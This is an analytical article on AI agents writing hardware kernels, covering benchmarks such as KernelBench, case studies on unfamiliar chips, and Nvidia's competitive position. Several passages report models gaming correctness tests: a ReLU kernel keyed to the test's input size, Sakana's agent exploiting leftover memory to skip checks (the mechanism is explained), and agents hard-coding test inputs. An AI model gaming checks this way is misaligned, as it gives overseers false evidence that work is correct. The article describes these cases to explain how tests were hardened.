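The test program checks correctness by giving both versions the same random numbers and comparing the outputs, allowing for small rounding differences. Then it times both. The main score, fast_p, is the percentage of kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. If 80 of 100 kernels are correct, and 30 of those are faster than PyTorch, including 10 that are more than twice as fast, then fast_1 is 30% and fast_2 is 10%.

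In early 2025, the best models matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks, according to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026). They did better when they could see their errors and timings. Ten rounds of revision raised DeepSeek-R1's score on the chains of operations from 36% to 72%.

Correctness is no longer much of an obstacle on these tasks. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on Nvidia's H200 in May 2026, with five attempts per task and no feedback. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct kernel for at least 96% of the tasks at every level. Under the original rules, its correct kernels ran on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. Under stricter rules, the average fell to 0.88 times PyTorch's speed, though GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on about half of the tasks. Stronger models have come out since.

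### One line of PyTorch

Most of that drop came from a single setting, TF32, which KernelBench had left off. Recent Nvidia GPUs have special units for matrix multiplication, but by default PyTorch doesn't use them for 32-bit numbers, because they round the inputs slightly. Turning on TF32 takes one line of code and lets PyTorch use these units, which can make a large multiplication up to eight times as fast.

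A small invented example shows how much this can flatter an average:

| Task | PyTorch, default | PyTorch, TF32 on | AI's kernel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large matrix multiplication | 8 ms | 2 ms | 2 ms |
| Each of three other tasks | 1 ms | 1 ms | 1.25 ms |

Compared with default PyTorch, the AI's kernels are 4 times as fast on the first task and 0.8 times as fast on the other three, an average of 1.6. With TF32 on, the average falls to 0.85, and none of the AI's kernels is faster than PyTorch. Benchmarks usually report the geometric mean, which reduces the effect of one very large number, but here it also falls, from 1.2 to 0.85.

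The rest of the drop came from kernels that worked only on the test's inputs. One task was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones alone. The test used only numbers between 0 and 1, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the test's input size and returned the input unchanged. It passed with a measured speedup of 374 times. If the other 99 single-operation tasks showed no gain, that one result would raise the ordinary average speedup to 4.7 and the geometric mean to 1.06. Zhang and colleagues caught such kernels by also testing them on inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

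They also measured memory, which most speed tests ignore. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% needed more peak memory than PyTorch. That may not matter on a GPU with plenty of memory, but on Corsair, where the weights and the KV cache share 2 GB of SRAM, a faster kernel that needs more memory could be useless.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known failure of this kind came in February 2025, when the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent called the AI CUDA Engineer and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Sakana soon had to withdraw its headline figures. Chun (2026) recounts in *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* that the agent had found a memory exploit that let some kernels skip the correctness check.

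Such an exploit can be very simple. A test program might run the PyTorch version first and then release the memory that holds the correct answer. When the new kernel allocates memory for its output, it may get the same block, with the answer still in it. A kernel that does nothing would then finish almost instantly and pass. The test can prevent this by running the new kernel first, or by overwriting the memory with junk before the new kernel runs.

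Researchers have since made their tests harder to cheat. Sakana's team published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, and others now use hidden inputs, better-configured baselines and programs that search the code for shortcuts. *D2K-Bench* (2026) also lists SOL-ExecBench, which scores kernels against the calculated limits of the hardware, so a slow baseline can't inflate the score. Infinity's figure of 92% of theoretical peak on Corsair is also relative to a hardware limit, which makes it more informative than the company's 14-fold gain over its own first version on the H100.

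### From 92% to 14% on a Huawei chip

*Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compares how models perform on familiar and unfamiliar chips. It tested them on the same KernelBench tasks in CUDA and in Ascend C, a language with little public code that is used for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. With four attempts per task, GPT-5.2 solved 92% of the single-operation tasks in CUDA and 14% in Ascend C. On tasks that chain operations together, it solved 90% in CUDA and 2% in Ascend C.

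The tasks and the model were the same, so GPT-5.2's skill at CUDA must depend heavily on the CUDA code it had seen in training. Infinity says it has solved this problem.

Zheng and colleagues then tried to close the gap without retraining the model. Their system, EvoKernel, keeps a memory of earlier attempts, with working code, error messages and templates for Ascend's programming interface. Each item in memory has a score, Q, for how useful it has been. After an attempt that used the item, the system updates the score:

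Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

When the goal is a first working kernel, r is 1 if the attempt works and −1 if it doesn't, and α sets how fast the score changes. With α at 0.1, an item that starts at 0 rises to 0.1 after one success and 0.19 after two. A failure then lowers it to about 0.07. The system mostly gives the model high-scoring items, so advice that keeps leading to broken kernels gradually drops out of use.

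Every method in this table used GPT-5.2 and had 30 attempts per task. The figures are the share of tasks with a correct kernel at the end.

| Method | Single operations | Chains | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate attempts, no feedback | 19% | 3% | 11% |
| Revision after feedback | 41% | 3% | 22% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 70% | 22% | 46% |
| EvoKernel | 90% | 76% | 83% |

Feedback alone doubled the overall result but hardly helped with the harder tasks. Memory helped much more, because a lesson from a simple operation could be reused in a chain of operations. That is encouraging for Ignition, which also saves its successes and failures. Weaker models gained far less, so memory helps little if the model can't use it. EvoKernel got DeepSeek-V3.2 to only 9.5% and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to 5.5%.

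The study is less helpful on speed because it compares EvoKernel's kernels with the system's own first working drafts, which are easy to beat. The final kernels were a median of 3.6 times as fast as those drafts.

### What a manual is worth

Google's TPU is an older and better-known accelerator, but few people write kernels in Pallas, Google's language for programming it. In *MultiKernelBench* (2025), a benchmark of 285 tasks for several kinds of chips, the best model got about 8% to 11% of its Pallas kernels right on the first try.

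*JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Google, looked for the cause. It gave the small model Gemini 3 Flash up to 144 attempts at each of 50 tasks on a recent TPU. When the model wrote each kernel from scratch without feedback, more than 99% of attempts failed to compile or crashed immediately, mostly because it made up Pallas commands or misused real ones. The model solved 13 of the 50 tasks.

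With error messages and timings after each attempt, Flash solved 32 tasks. When the team kept the same search method but added a summary of the chip, a command reference, sample code and a list of rules to the prompt, it solved 48, and the share of correct attempts rose from 5.8% to 37.3%. Without the documentation, a bigger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also did better than Flash, but only 17% of its attempts were correct on a sample of five tasks. Many of Pallas's rules never appear in the error messages, so they would have been hard to find by trial and error.

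The best method in the study, a search program called Autocomp, produced kernels that were on average 1.36 times as fast as the output of XLA, Google's compiler. This average is slightly high because the study counted any kernel slower than XLA's as equal to it, so that a slow but correct kernel wouldn't score worse than an incorrect one.

On the eight tasks for which Google already had kernels hand-tuned by experts, those kernels averaged 2.08 times XLA's speed and Autocomp's averaged 1.60 times. Autocomp beat the experts on two of these tasks but failed completely on two others, the paged attention that vLLM relies on, which may be the kernel a chatbot service needs most, and a variant for requests of different lengths.

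A similar study, *NPUEval* (Kalade, 2025), had worse results on AMD's NPU, an accelerator separate from its GPUs, but it tested older models. It covered 102 common operations and measured how well each kernel used the chip's ability to process many numbers at once. A few kernels scored above 50%, but the average was around 10%, according to *CANN Bench* (2026).

### New instructions on an old chip family

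A chip's instruction set can also become unfamiliar when its maker adds instructions. Arm, whose processor designs are in most phones, has done this several times. Its older Neon and SVE instructions work on rows of numbers, while the newer SME2 instructions work on square tiles of a matrix, and using them well means restructuring the kernel.

*KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study by Carnegie Mellon University and Arm, tested six models on 99 kernels for these processors. An agent could compile its code, run it on the real chip or inspect the resulting machine instructions, up to 40 times in total.

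On SVE, the agents' results depended on the code they were compared with. Their best result against ncnn, a popular open-source library, was 2.74 times as fast, but their best against KleidiAI, which Arm's engineers tune by hand, was only 0.70 times as fast. Across all the SVE kernels, the agents gained most where the existing code was weakest. In one case, the existing code was only 1.3 times as fast as a plain loop, and the agents' code was six times as fast as the existing code.

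Results on SME2 varied by model. The table compares three models on the same six KleidiAI operations, where 1 is the speed of Arm's own kernels for each instruction set. Each model had three runs at every kernel, producing 18 final versions.

| Model | SVE | SME2 | SME2 versions that used tiles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 15 of 18 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 5 of 18 |
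| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1 of 18 |

Claude Opus 4.8 mostly adopted the new instructions, and on one matrix multiplication its code reached 94% of the speed of the experts' code. GLM-5.3 was slightly better on SVE but usually kept writing familiar kinds of code. So a good score on a familiar instruction set is weak evidence of how well a model will do on the next one. But the Opus results varied a lot between runs, and six operations are a small sample.

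Arm's manuals didn't help GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, on SVE. On SME2 they raised its score from 0.083 to 0.130, but only because it went back to Neon more often and made fewer mistakes. A list of common SME2 errors to avoid raised the score to 0.167 but made a quarter of the kernels worse. An agent writing for a new accelerator has no equivalent of Neon to go back to, so it has to learn the new instructions.

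### Twelve days on a FuriosaAI chip

Chun describes the project most similar to Infinity's work on Corsair. FuriosaAI, a South Korean startup, makes an inference accelerator called RNGD. Programmers write code for it in a new Rust-based language that has little documentation. In September 2026, Chun's team entered a public competition to speed up three kernels from Google's Gemma-4-12B on this chip. Agents using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra wrote all the code, with up to 36 working at once.

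The agents first studied the chip, much as Ignition does. They summarized the manual and checked the summary against it, then wrote tiny test programs to measure the hardware. One of these showed that the chip's two halves together read weights only 1.47 times as fast as one half alone, which changed how fast they could expect any kernel to run. The agents also turned compiler errors into a list of 141 rules about what the language allows. When the organizers updated the compiler halfway through, the agents had to recheck the rules.

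After 12 days, the three kernels were 3.75, 11.17 and 19.16 times as fast as the organizers' versions, a geometric mean of 9.3. The organizers' grading program measured these speeds, and the entry ranked 7th of 79 on the public leaderboard. Much of the gain reflects a slow baseline, since the organizers' version of the third kernel took 21 times as long as the chip needs just to read the weights. But the final kernels ran at 80% to 90% of the speed that reading the weights allows, which leaves little room for improvement.

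This makes Infinity's 92% on Corsair easier to believe. The two figures are measured against different limits, memory speed on RNGD and arithmetic on Corsair, but both describe agents getting close to what a little-known chip can do. Infinity worked much faster, producing a good matrix multiplication in 10 hours. Chun's team shared its chips with other entrants and could run only two jobs at a time, each for at most 70 seconds, so limited access to the hardware may explain part of the difference.

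The project's agents first ranked their ideas by the compiler's predicted running time, but four changes with predicted gains of 7% to 14% gained less than 3% on the real chip. Infinity's MemoryScope could make similar errors whenever it has to estimate a layout's speed.

The agents also cheated by proposing kernels that hard-coded facts about the test inputs, such as the position of the token, which was always 137. The team accepted these kernels to see how far they could push the score, then banned them. Chun leaves all 44 affected submissions out of the results. The organizers switched to more varied inputs, on which most of the shortcuts would have failed.

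Chun's agents also had a manual and three working kernels to start from. They always ran with the knowledge they had collected, so the study can't show how much it helped.

An earlier benchmark, KernelCraft, is a closer test of Infinity's claim about instruction sets, because agents had to write code almost at the level of the chip's own commands. It has 33 tasks on three little-known instruction sets, and the agents got the documentation, a compiler and a simulator. According to *Contour* (2026), they could "sometimes produce correct, performance-competitive kernels."

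### Meta and OpenAI use AI-written kernels

Large companies already rely on this kind of software. Meta's *KernelEvolve* is the most relevant example because it also writes kernels for Meta's own chip, MTIA, whose manuals aren't public. Engineers put the manuals in a searchable library. When a kernel fails to compile or waits too long for memory, the system adds the relevant pages to the model's prompt. It then tries hundreds of versions and builds on the best ones.

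In a test of 160 basic PyTorch operations on Nvidia, AMD and Meta's MTIA chips, all 480 kernels were correct. The model did as well on the unfamiliar MTIA chips as on the familiar ones, at least on simple tasks. However, MTIA already has a compiler for Triton, which a startup's chip may lack. The model could therefore write in a language it knew and had to learn only Meta's additions.

Meta reports that *KernelEvolve* raised the inference throughput of one advertising model in production by more than 60% on Nvidia GPUs, compared with a version that already used Nvidia's libraries and PyTorch's compiler. The training throughput of another advertising model rose by more than 25% on MTIA. Meta measured both gains itself, but they are believable partly because its models use many unusual operations that no vendor has tuned.

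The system's kernels can be slower than code a vendor has already tuned. On one type of convolution, an operation that slides a small filter along the data, its kernel was up to 1.6 times as fast as PyTorch's best version at the sizes Meta uses, but half as fast at a much larger size. Meta's blog post claims that all 250 KernelBench kernels were correct and faster than PyTorch, but the paper's evaluation reports only their correctness.

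OpenAI has gone furthest in using a model to speed up its own service. Its *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the company's production kernels on its own, and that this and the model's other kernel work cut the total cost of serving models by 20%, equivalent to 25% more output for the same money. OpenAI measured this itself and hasn't published the details. It had also trained the model to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, two languages it maintains, so the work was about as familiar to the model as it could be.

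Gains can be much smaller when the existing software is very good. *KForge* (2026) reports that code written by two cooperating agents beat Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM at running gpt-oss-20b on a Blackwell GPU, but argues that "gains in the low single digits" are worth having at scale.

A faster kernel also doesn't speed up every part of a model equally. Huang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 rewrite 18 kernels for two small language models on an Amazon server processor. Measured on their own, the new kernels were about 1.5 times as fast. Prefill became 30% to 57% faster, but decode only 4% to 10%, probably because decode spends most of its time waiting for memory. A test of the models' text predictions showed no loss of quality.

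### How much of this carries over to Infinity?

Infinity's claim that agents can quickly write correct, fast kernels for a little-known chip is probably true. Chun's agents did it on RNGD, and Meta's did it on MTIA. Like Ignition, both used knowledge of the chip, a store of past results and constant testing on the hardware. A fast matrix multiplication on Corsair within hours would be impressive but consistent with these results.

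The claim about instruction sets absent from training data needs qualifying, because in every successful case someone gave the agents a manual, working code or a compiler for a language they partly knew. Infinity probably had all three because d-Matrix was its partner. A poorly documented chip would be a harder test, and the Pallas results suggest that feedback from the hardware wouldn't fully make up for the lack of documentation.

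The tests give less support to the idea that Ignition can replace a chipmaker's best engineers. Hand-tuned kernels still beat the agents' kernels overall on Google's TPU and on Arm's processors, and the agents had particular trouble with attention, which every language model on Corsair needs. This may not matter much at first to a startup with few kernels of its own, because a correct kernel that runs at 70% of the speed of an expert's is far better than none.

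These studies also mostly test kernels one at a time, so they don't show that an agent can write "every layer" of a model's software, as Infinity says Ignition did, or keep it working as models change. They also can't confirm the 34% lead over vLLM. Meta's and OpenAI's gains are similar in size, but Meta's came from unusual models and OpenAI's from its own service, while Infinity reports its lead on one of the most common open models.

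They also don't show that Ignition is better than what a chipmaker could build itself. Chun's team used two commercial models and has published its prompts, profiler and test for accepting changes. Infinity could find out whether Ignition is better by running it on *JAXBench* or *KernelShift*, which are both free to download and include kernels written by human experts.

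## Does software like this weaken Nvidia's position?

Software like Ignition could weaken Nvidia's hold on AI chips, mostly by helping AMD and other large chipmakers. It would do much less to weaken Nvidia's position in racks, networking and supply chain. d-Matrix, Infinity's only public chip partner, has since decided to put its next chip into Nvidia's racks.

In the funding announcement on Barchart, Nixon argues that "only a handful of chips could run AI well" because only Nvidia had spent decades on the software, and that Ignition removes this limit. He assumes that rival chips are good enough, that their software is what holds them back, and that agents can now write better software cheaply. Independent tests of AI-written kernels support the third assumption, at least for chips with good documentation. The first two are easiest to check on AMD's chips, because the research firm SemiAnalysis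 regularly tests them against Nvidia's.

### Nvidia's share of the market

The Next Web puts Nvidia's share of the data-center accelerator market at about 80%. Market share usually measures sales, so it leaves out many of the chips that Google and Amazon design and use themselves. Epoch AI, which counts computing power, estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's total and that Google's and Amazon's chips made up much of the rest.

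Startups such as d-Matrix have only a small part of the market. If these startups had 1% between them and Infinity helped them all double their sales, Nvidia would lose about one percentage point at most. Software like Infinity's could hurt Nvidia only if it helped AMD or the big cloud companies that design their own chips, but Google and Amazon have large software teams of their own.

Startups see their best chance in inference. In a widely cited forecast from late 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte estimated that inference would make up two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from half in 2025. That forecast is for computing, and spending may be split very differently. If inference uses twice as much computing as training, but each unit costs half as much, companies spend the same on both. Much inference also runs on GPUs that companies already own, so new chips can't compete for all of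 it.

### The same models on AMD and Nvidia chips

SemiAnalysis runs a free benchmark called InferenceX, which retests chips as their software changes. A full run uses close to 1,000 GPUs, according to *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026).

The table shows results up to July 22, 2026, from SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*. It compares AMD's MI355X with Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. The prompts had about 8,000 tokens and the answers about 1,000, and every user received 75 tokens a second. Both chips used 4-bit numbers and speculative decoding, and each ran the best software SemiAnalysis had validated for it.

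| Model | B200, output tokens per second per GPU | MI355X | AMD's gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 255 | 91 | −64% |
| Qwen3.5 | 1,244 | 519 | −58% |
| MiniMax M3 | 956 | 728 | −24% |

The chips have similar specifications. Both can read about 8 TB per second from external memory, and AMD's MI355X has 1.5 times as much of that memory. The hardware was also the same in every row, so it can't easily explain why AMD's gap is 24% on one model and 64% on another.

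If the hardware accounts for the entire 24% gap on M3 and slows AMD's chip by the same share on every model, better software could more than double the MI355X's speed on DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 91 to about 194 tokens a second. This is a crude estimate, because each model uses a chip differently. But AMD did best on M3, the model its engineers had spent so much time tuning.

AMD's software has also improved quickly. Between December 2025 and January 2026, its throughput on DeepSeek R1 almost doubled on the same chips at the same speed per user. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) rated AMD level with the B200 on M3 by late July. The table may differ because it uses a run from July 3 and only one speed per user. SemiAnalysis once gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia, but now gives it a "great chance of success" if AMD solves its rack problems and its shortage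 of GPUs for testing.

In February, AMD's main weakness was combining optimizations. Large AI labs store numbers at 4 bits, run prefill and decode on separate GPUs, and spread a model's experts over many GPUs. Patel and colleagues found that AMD's versions of these techniques often worked well individually but poorly together. Agents that write one fast kernel at a time won't necessarily fix this, because the problem can be in how the kernels and the communication between chips work together.

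AMD objects that the choice of settings matters. It argues in *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* that many customers use 8-bit numbers. With that format and no speculative decoding, it found the MI355X cheaper per token on DeepSeek R1 than Nvidia's GB300 when serving many users at 60 or more tokens a second each. That is a fair point for customers who run models this way, but it doesn't apply to those who want the lowest cost and are willing to use every available technique.

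### When a different engine changes the winner

In August, SemiAnalysis added a test of AI agents, which Quilici, Shan and Ibarra describe in *AgentX* (2026). The test replays recorded coding sessions in which the model's context can exceed a million tokens and the engine can reuse over 95% of the KV cache.

On this test, AMD's results depend heavily on the inference engine. For the model GLM 5.3, Nvidia's chips were up to five times cheaper per token when both companies' chips ran SGLang and each user got 150 tokens a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*. According to a companion article, AMD's MI355X beat Nvidia's GB300 on part of the range when it ran ATOM, AMD's own engine. The two results cover different speeds and measures, so they don't show that ATOM closed the fivefold gap. But a buyer who tested only SGLang could reject a chip that would have been the better choice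 with other software.

AMD also did well on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. When a complete response took 40 to 60 seconds, the MI355X with ATOM delivered more performance per dollar than the GB300 with vLLM. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* praises the result but urges AMD to add the improvements to vLLM, because many customers won't use a chipmaker's own engine.

Some of AMD's problems come from small omissions. During long sessions, an engine can move parts of the KV cache to the server's main memory to make room on the GPU. AMD's software platform, ROCm, had no function for copying many pieces in one batch until version 7.14, so vLLM had to copy them one after another. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* points out that a test with fixed prompt lengths would not have revealed this. An agent could probably write such a function quickly once someone noticed it was missing.

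Nvidia's chips can lack software too. Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, runs Kimi K3 poorly, partly because nobody has tuned the necessary kernels. All of CUDA is available on Hopper, so Nvidia's advantage must depend partly on engineers writing new kernels for each new model. That part of the advantage is the easiest for agents to reduce.

### Racks, cables and supply

Large customers buy whole systems, and a good kernel can't make up for a missing network. Nvidia's NVL72 racks connect 72 GPUs so closely that they can work on one model together, while a standard B200 server connects eight. Patel and colleagues found that when each user got 60 tokens a second, each GPU in a GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200, although the two are nearly the same GPU. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that owning a GPU costs $1.86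 an hour for the GB200 and $1.73 for the B200, so the customer gets nearly three times the output for about 8% more.

In the same comparison, running DeepSeek V4 Pro costs 0.6 to 1.6 cents per million tokens on the GB300 rack and 4.9 to 12.4 cents on the MI355X, about eight to nine times as much. The B200 was 2.8 times as fast as the MI355X on this model, and the rack made Nvidia's GPUs almost three times as fast in the earlier test. Multiplying the two factors gives about eight. The tests used different models and measures, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the rack could matter as much as everything else combined.

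In the February test, the rack's advantage almost disappeared at 130 tokens a second per user, and the rack was the more expensive option. On MiniMax M3 in AgentX, ordinary B200 and B300 servers beat their rack-scale counterparts.

AMD's competitor to Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack is Helios, a rack of 72 MI455X chips. According to Burke (2026), in *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72*, AMD claims that Helios has 15% more 4-bit computing power and 50% more memory than Vera Rubin. If those figures hold up in use, Nixon is right that a rival's hardware can compete.

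However, Helios is proving difficult to produce, and no inference software can fix its problems. Shan and colleagues report that the chips' signals are too weak for most of the copper links inside the rack, so each rack needs over 550 extra components to restore them. Another 1,728 cables run to the network switches, and each can fail during assembly. Nvidia had trouble with similar cables in its Blackwell racks and removed them from Vera Rubin. AMD also dropped a plan to give each chip up to 1 TB of additional memory, probably because memory is scarce.

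Chipmakers can lose customers over both software and reliability. Microsoft bought AMD's MI300X accelerator but skipped the next two versions because of unreliable memory and poor software. It has now agreed to deploy AMD's Helios, which is a good sign for AMD, but price makes it hard to tell from recent deals how much AMD's software has improved. AMD is offering OpenAI and Meta rebates in its own shares that could be worth about 105% of what they pay, if they buy enough chips and the share price reaches $600.

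### Why would a chipmaker need Infinity?

Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, used Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD chips. Anthropic plans to deploy 2 gigawatts of those chips. Shan and colleagues, who report this, don't give the resulting speed, so it isn't evidence that Claude matched years of manual tuning. The example still supports Nixon's claim that agents make it much easier to switch chips. It's less encouraging for Infinity, because a chip customer did the work with a general-purpose model and without a specialist startup.

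AMD's chips were a relatively easy case. AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are open source, so an agent has a lot of code to read, and Anthropic has some of the best AI engineers. A startup with an undocumented instruction set and a small staff could benefit more from Infinity's decompilers, debuggers and experience. But Infinity would have to reuse those tools on several chips to recover their cost.

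Agents also need chips to test their code on. An engineer at AMD used to need a couple of servers to work on large inference systems. Now one engineer can run dozens of agents, all of which need GPUs. AMD has less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity that Nvidia reserves for its own developers, according to Shan and colleagues. AMD's next chip, the MI455X, will make the shortage worse because its instruction set is completely different from the MI355X's, and AMD has to test software on both. Nvidia's Rubin chips are much closer to its Blackwell chips. So even if an agent writes kernels for almost nothing, testing them can remain expensive, and more so for AMD than for Nvidia.

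### Nvidia has agents too

Nvidia can use the same models, which are best at writing CUDA code, and it has more chips for testing. If an agent made Nvidia's and a rival's kernels 30% faster, Nvidia's relative lead would stay the same.

But Nvidia often has less to gain. In the February results, H200 performance with TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own engine, didn't change over four months because it was already close to its limit. AMD nearly doubled its throughput on another chip in less than two months. Agents should therefore help AMD more on established models, where Nvidia's engineers have already found most of the improvements.

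New hardware gives Nvidia room to improve again. Nvidia reports that on AgentX, Vera Rubin produces up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300. That figure is a best case, measured on DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens a second per user. Even if AMD catches up with Blackwell's software, customers may have moved on to Rubin by then.

### Free engines already run on several chips

A customer who wants an alternative to Nvidia can already run vLLM and SGLang on AMD's GPUs. AMD has been adding its improvements to the official versions instead of keeping separate copies. The AgentX project alone led to more than 70 proposed changes to open-source software.

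Software that officially supports AMD's chips can still fail on them. In February, Patel and colleagues found that the current official version of vLLM crashed on AMD's MI355X. Developers can prevent such failures with tests that every code change must pass before it is accepted. AMD wanted to have at least 90% as many of these tests for its chips by its July event as vLLM had for Nvidia's, but it missed that target after managers moved GPUs away from the team. Without the tests, a developer who improves vLLM for Nvidia can unknowingly break it for AMD.

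This leaves work for agents, but not necessarily for Infinity. If AMD's staff use agents to fix vLLM and publish the result, AMD becomes a stronger competitor and every customer gets the software for free. Nvidia's position could then weaken considerably without Infinity earning anything.

### d-Matrix moves into Nvidia's racks

d-Matrix started working with Nvidia before Infinity announced its funding. In July, the two companies agreed to combine their hardware in one system, with the cloud company Parasail as the first customer, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia teams up with chip rival d-Matrix instead of fighting it* (2026). Parasail, which uses Corsair only for decode, says this generates tokens up to ten times as fast.

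On September 10, d-Matrix (2026) announced that it would use NVLink Fusion for Raptor, its next chip. NVLink Fusion lets other companies connect their processors through NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, and gives those companies access to Nvidia's rack design, cooling and suppliers. Racks with Raptor will contain Nvidia's Vera processors, NVLink switches, network cards and Ethernet equipment.

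d-Matrix has good reasons to do this. As Nvidia puts it in its own post on the partnership, building a custom chip is hard, but "Deploying one at scale is harder." A chipmaker has to connect its chips, test the network, design and certify a rack, and find suppliers for all the parts. Nvidia offers 3 TB per second of bandwidth for each chip and a third of the delay of standard Ethernet. That could help d-Matrix in particular, because message delays can already hold Corsair back.

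In October, The Information's *Nvidia to Invest in Chip Rival d-Matrix as Its Challengers Choose Partnership* reported that Nvidia planned to buy a stake in d-Matrix, citing three people with knowledge of the plan. Neither company appears to have announced a completed deal by early December, but the rack partnership doesn't depend on the investment.

### Is Nvidia absorbing its rivals?

Nvidia has made similar arrangements with other chipmakers. It announced a partnership with the startup SambaNova before the one with d-Matrix, according to Chen's *Nvidia expands alliance strategy as AI chip ecosystem shifts toward collaboration* (2026). Amazon is designing its Trainium4 chip to work with NVLink Fusion, and Intel and Samsung are among the other partners.

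Groq is the clearest case of Nvidia absorbing a competitor. In December 2025, Nvidia signed a $20 billion licensing agreement with Groq, which makes inference chips, according to Nexithon Technologies. Nvidia now sells a system called Groq 3 LPX. Groq's chips, like d-Matrix's, rely on fast on-chip memory to give quick replies, so the system competes directly with d-Matrix's Raptor. d-Matrix will therefore depend on a direct competitor for racks and switches.

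Nvidia might still welcome d-Matrix. Suppose a rack costs $4 million, including $3 million for accelerators. If the customer chooses d-Matrix's Raptor, Nvidia loses the $3 million but can still sell most of the other equipment, whereas it sells nothing if the customer chooses AMD's Helios. A customer may also put Raptor racks next to Nvidia GPUs, as d-Matrix recommends for coding assistants, in which case Nvidia sells accelerators too.

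Good software for Raptor would therefore take some chip sales away from Nvidia but make Nvidia's racks more useful. This complicates Nixon's argument, because even if Ignition does everything he promises, Nvidia could still collect money from many of the customers who switch.

Mixed systems could still be good for Infinity. If a data center has four kinds of chips, there are 12 ways to run prefill on one kind and decode on another. Each pairing may need its own way of converting the KV cache, and every new model needs fast kernels for both kinds of chips. AMD plans to split the work the same way with the chipmaker Cerebras, so the demand wouldn't be limited to Nvidia's partners.

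Infinity would compete with Nvidia for this work. Nvidia's Dynamo software already coordinates prefill and decode on separate GPUs and works with several inference engines. If Nvidia adapted Dynamo to Raptor, d-Matrix would mainly need kernels for its own chip. Infinity has already done that work for Corsair, but it's a smaller job than supplying the software for the whole system.

None of this will affect Nvidia's sales soon. d-Matrix expects to finish designing Raptor by the end of 2026 and to have the first chips in Nvidia's racks in the last quarter of 2027. Nexithon gives a 65% chance that another company's inference chip will ship in volume in a mainstream Nvidia rack by the end of 2027. That seems optimistic for Raptor, which would have at most three months to reach high volume, though another partner's chip could do so earlier.

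### Other companies trying to loosen Nvidia's hold

Modular relies on a compiler that lets engineers write a kernel once in its programming language, Mojo, and compile it for GPUs from different makers. Its co-founder Chris Lattner created LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. Luminal and Daisytuner also work on compilers, though Daisytuner combines its compiler with agents. A good compiler produces the same result every time and improves many kernels at once, but people have to extend it for each new chip. Ignition might be able to do that work, so the two approaches could be combined.

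Gimlet Labs lets developers move models between chips without writing code. It launched in October 2025 with $12 million in funding, and its investors include Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Gimlet can also split one request between different chips, as it did in its test of Corsair. That makes it a more direct competitor in mixed systems than a company that only supplies kernels. But Gimlet still needs fast kernels on every chip it uses, and Infinity could supply some of them.

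Inferact has the strongest position among developers. When they invested, Bornstein and colleagues noted that its leaders include Woosuk Kwon, who co-created vLLM, and three other maintainers, Simon Mo, Kaichao You and Roger Wang. With ten times Infinity's seed funding, Inferact can pay people to improve an engine that chipmakers also improve for free. A chipmaker gains more customers by supporting vLLM than by ordering a separate engine for each model. Infinity could respond by writing kernels that plug into vLLM, but would lose the advantage of designing the whole stack around one model.

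Infinigence, a Chinese company with roots at Tsinghua University, combines chips from several makers into shared pools of computing power. This is especially useful in China, where US export controls limit access to Nvidia's best chips and data centers often own a mixture of Chinese and foreign hardware. Customers rent computing power, and Infinigence's software chooses the chips. If this works well, most customers never have to think about CUDA. Infinigence still has to, and it must keep many models working on many chips, which gives it a strong reason to automate kernel writing.

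Marlowe goes further and builds data centers on chips other than Nvidia's. Its customers can buy AI computing without buying, installing or programming an unfamiliar chip. Marlowe deals with more of the practical obstacles than Ignition does, but its approach takes far more money, and the owner loses a lot if the chips stand idle. A company like Marlowe could become a customer of Infinity, whose pricing suits companies that run chips more than companies that make them.
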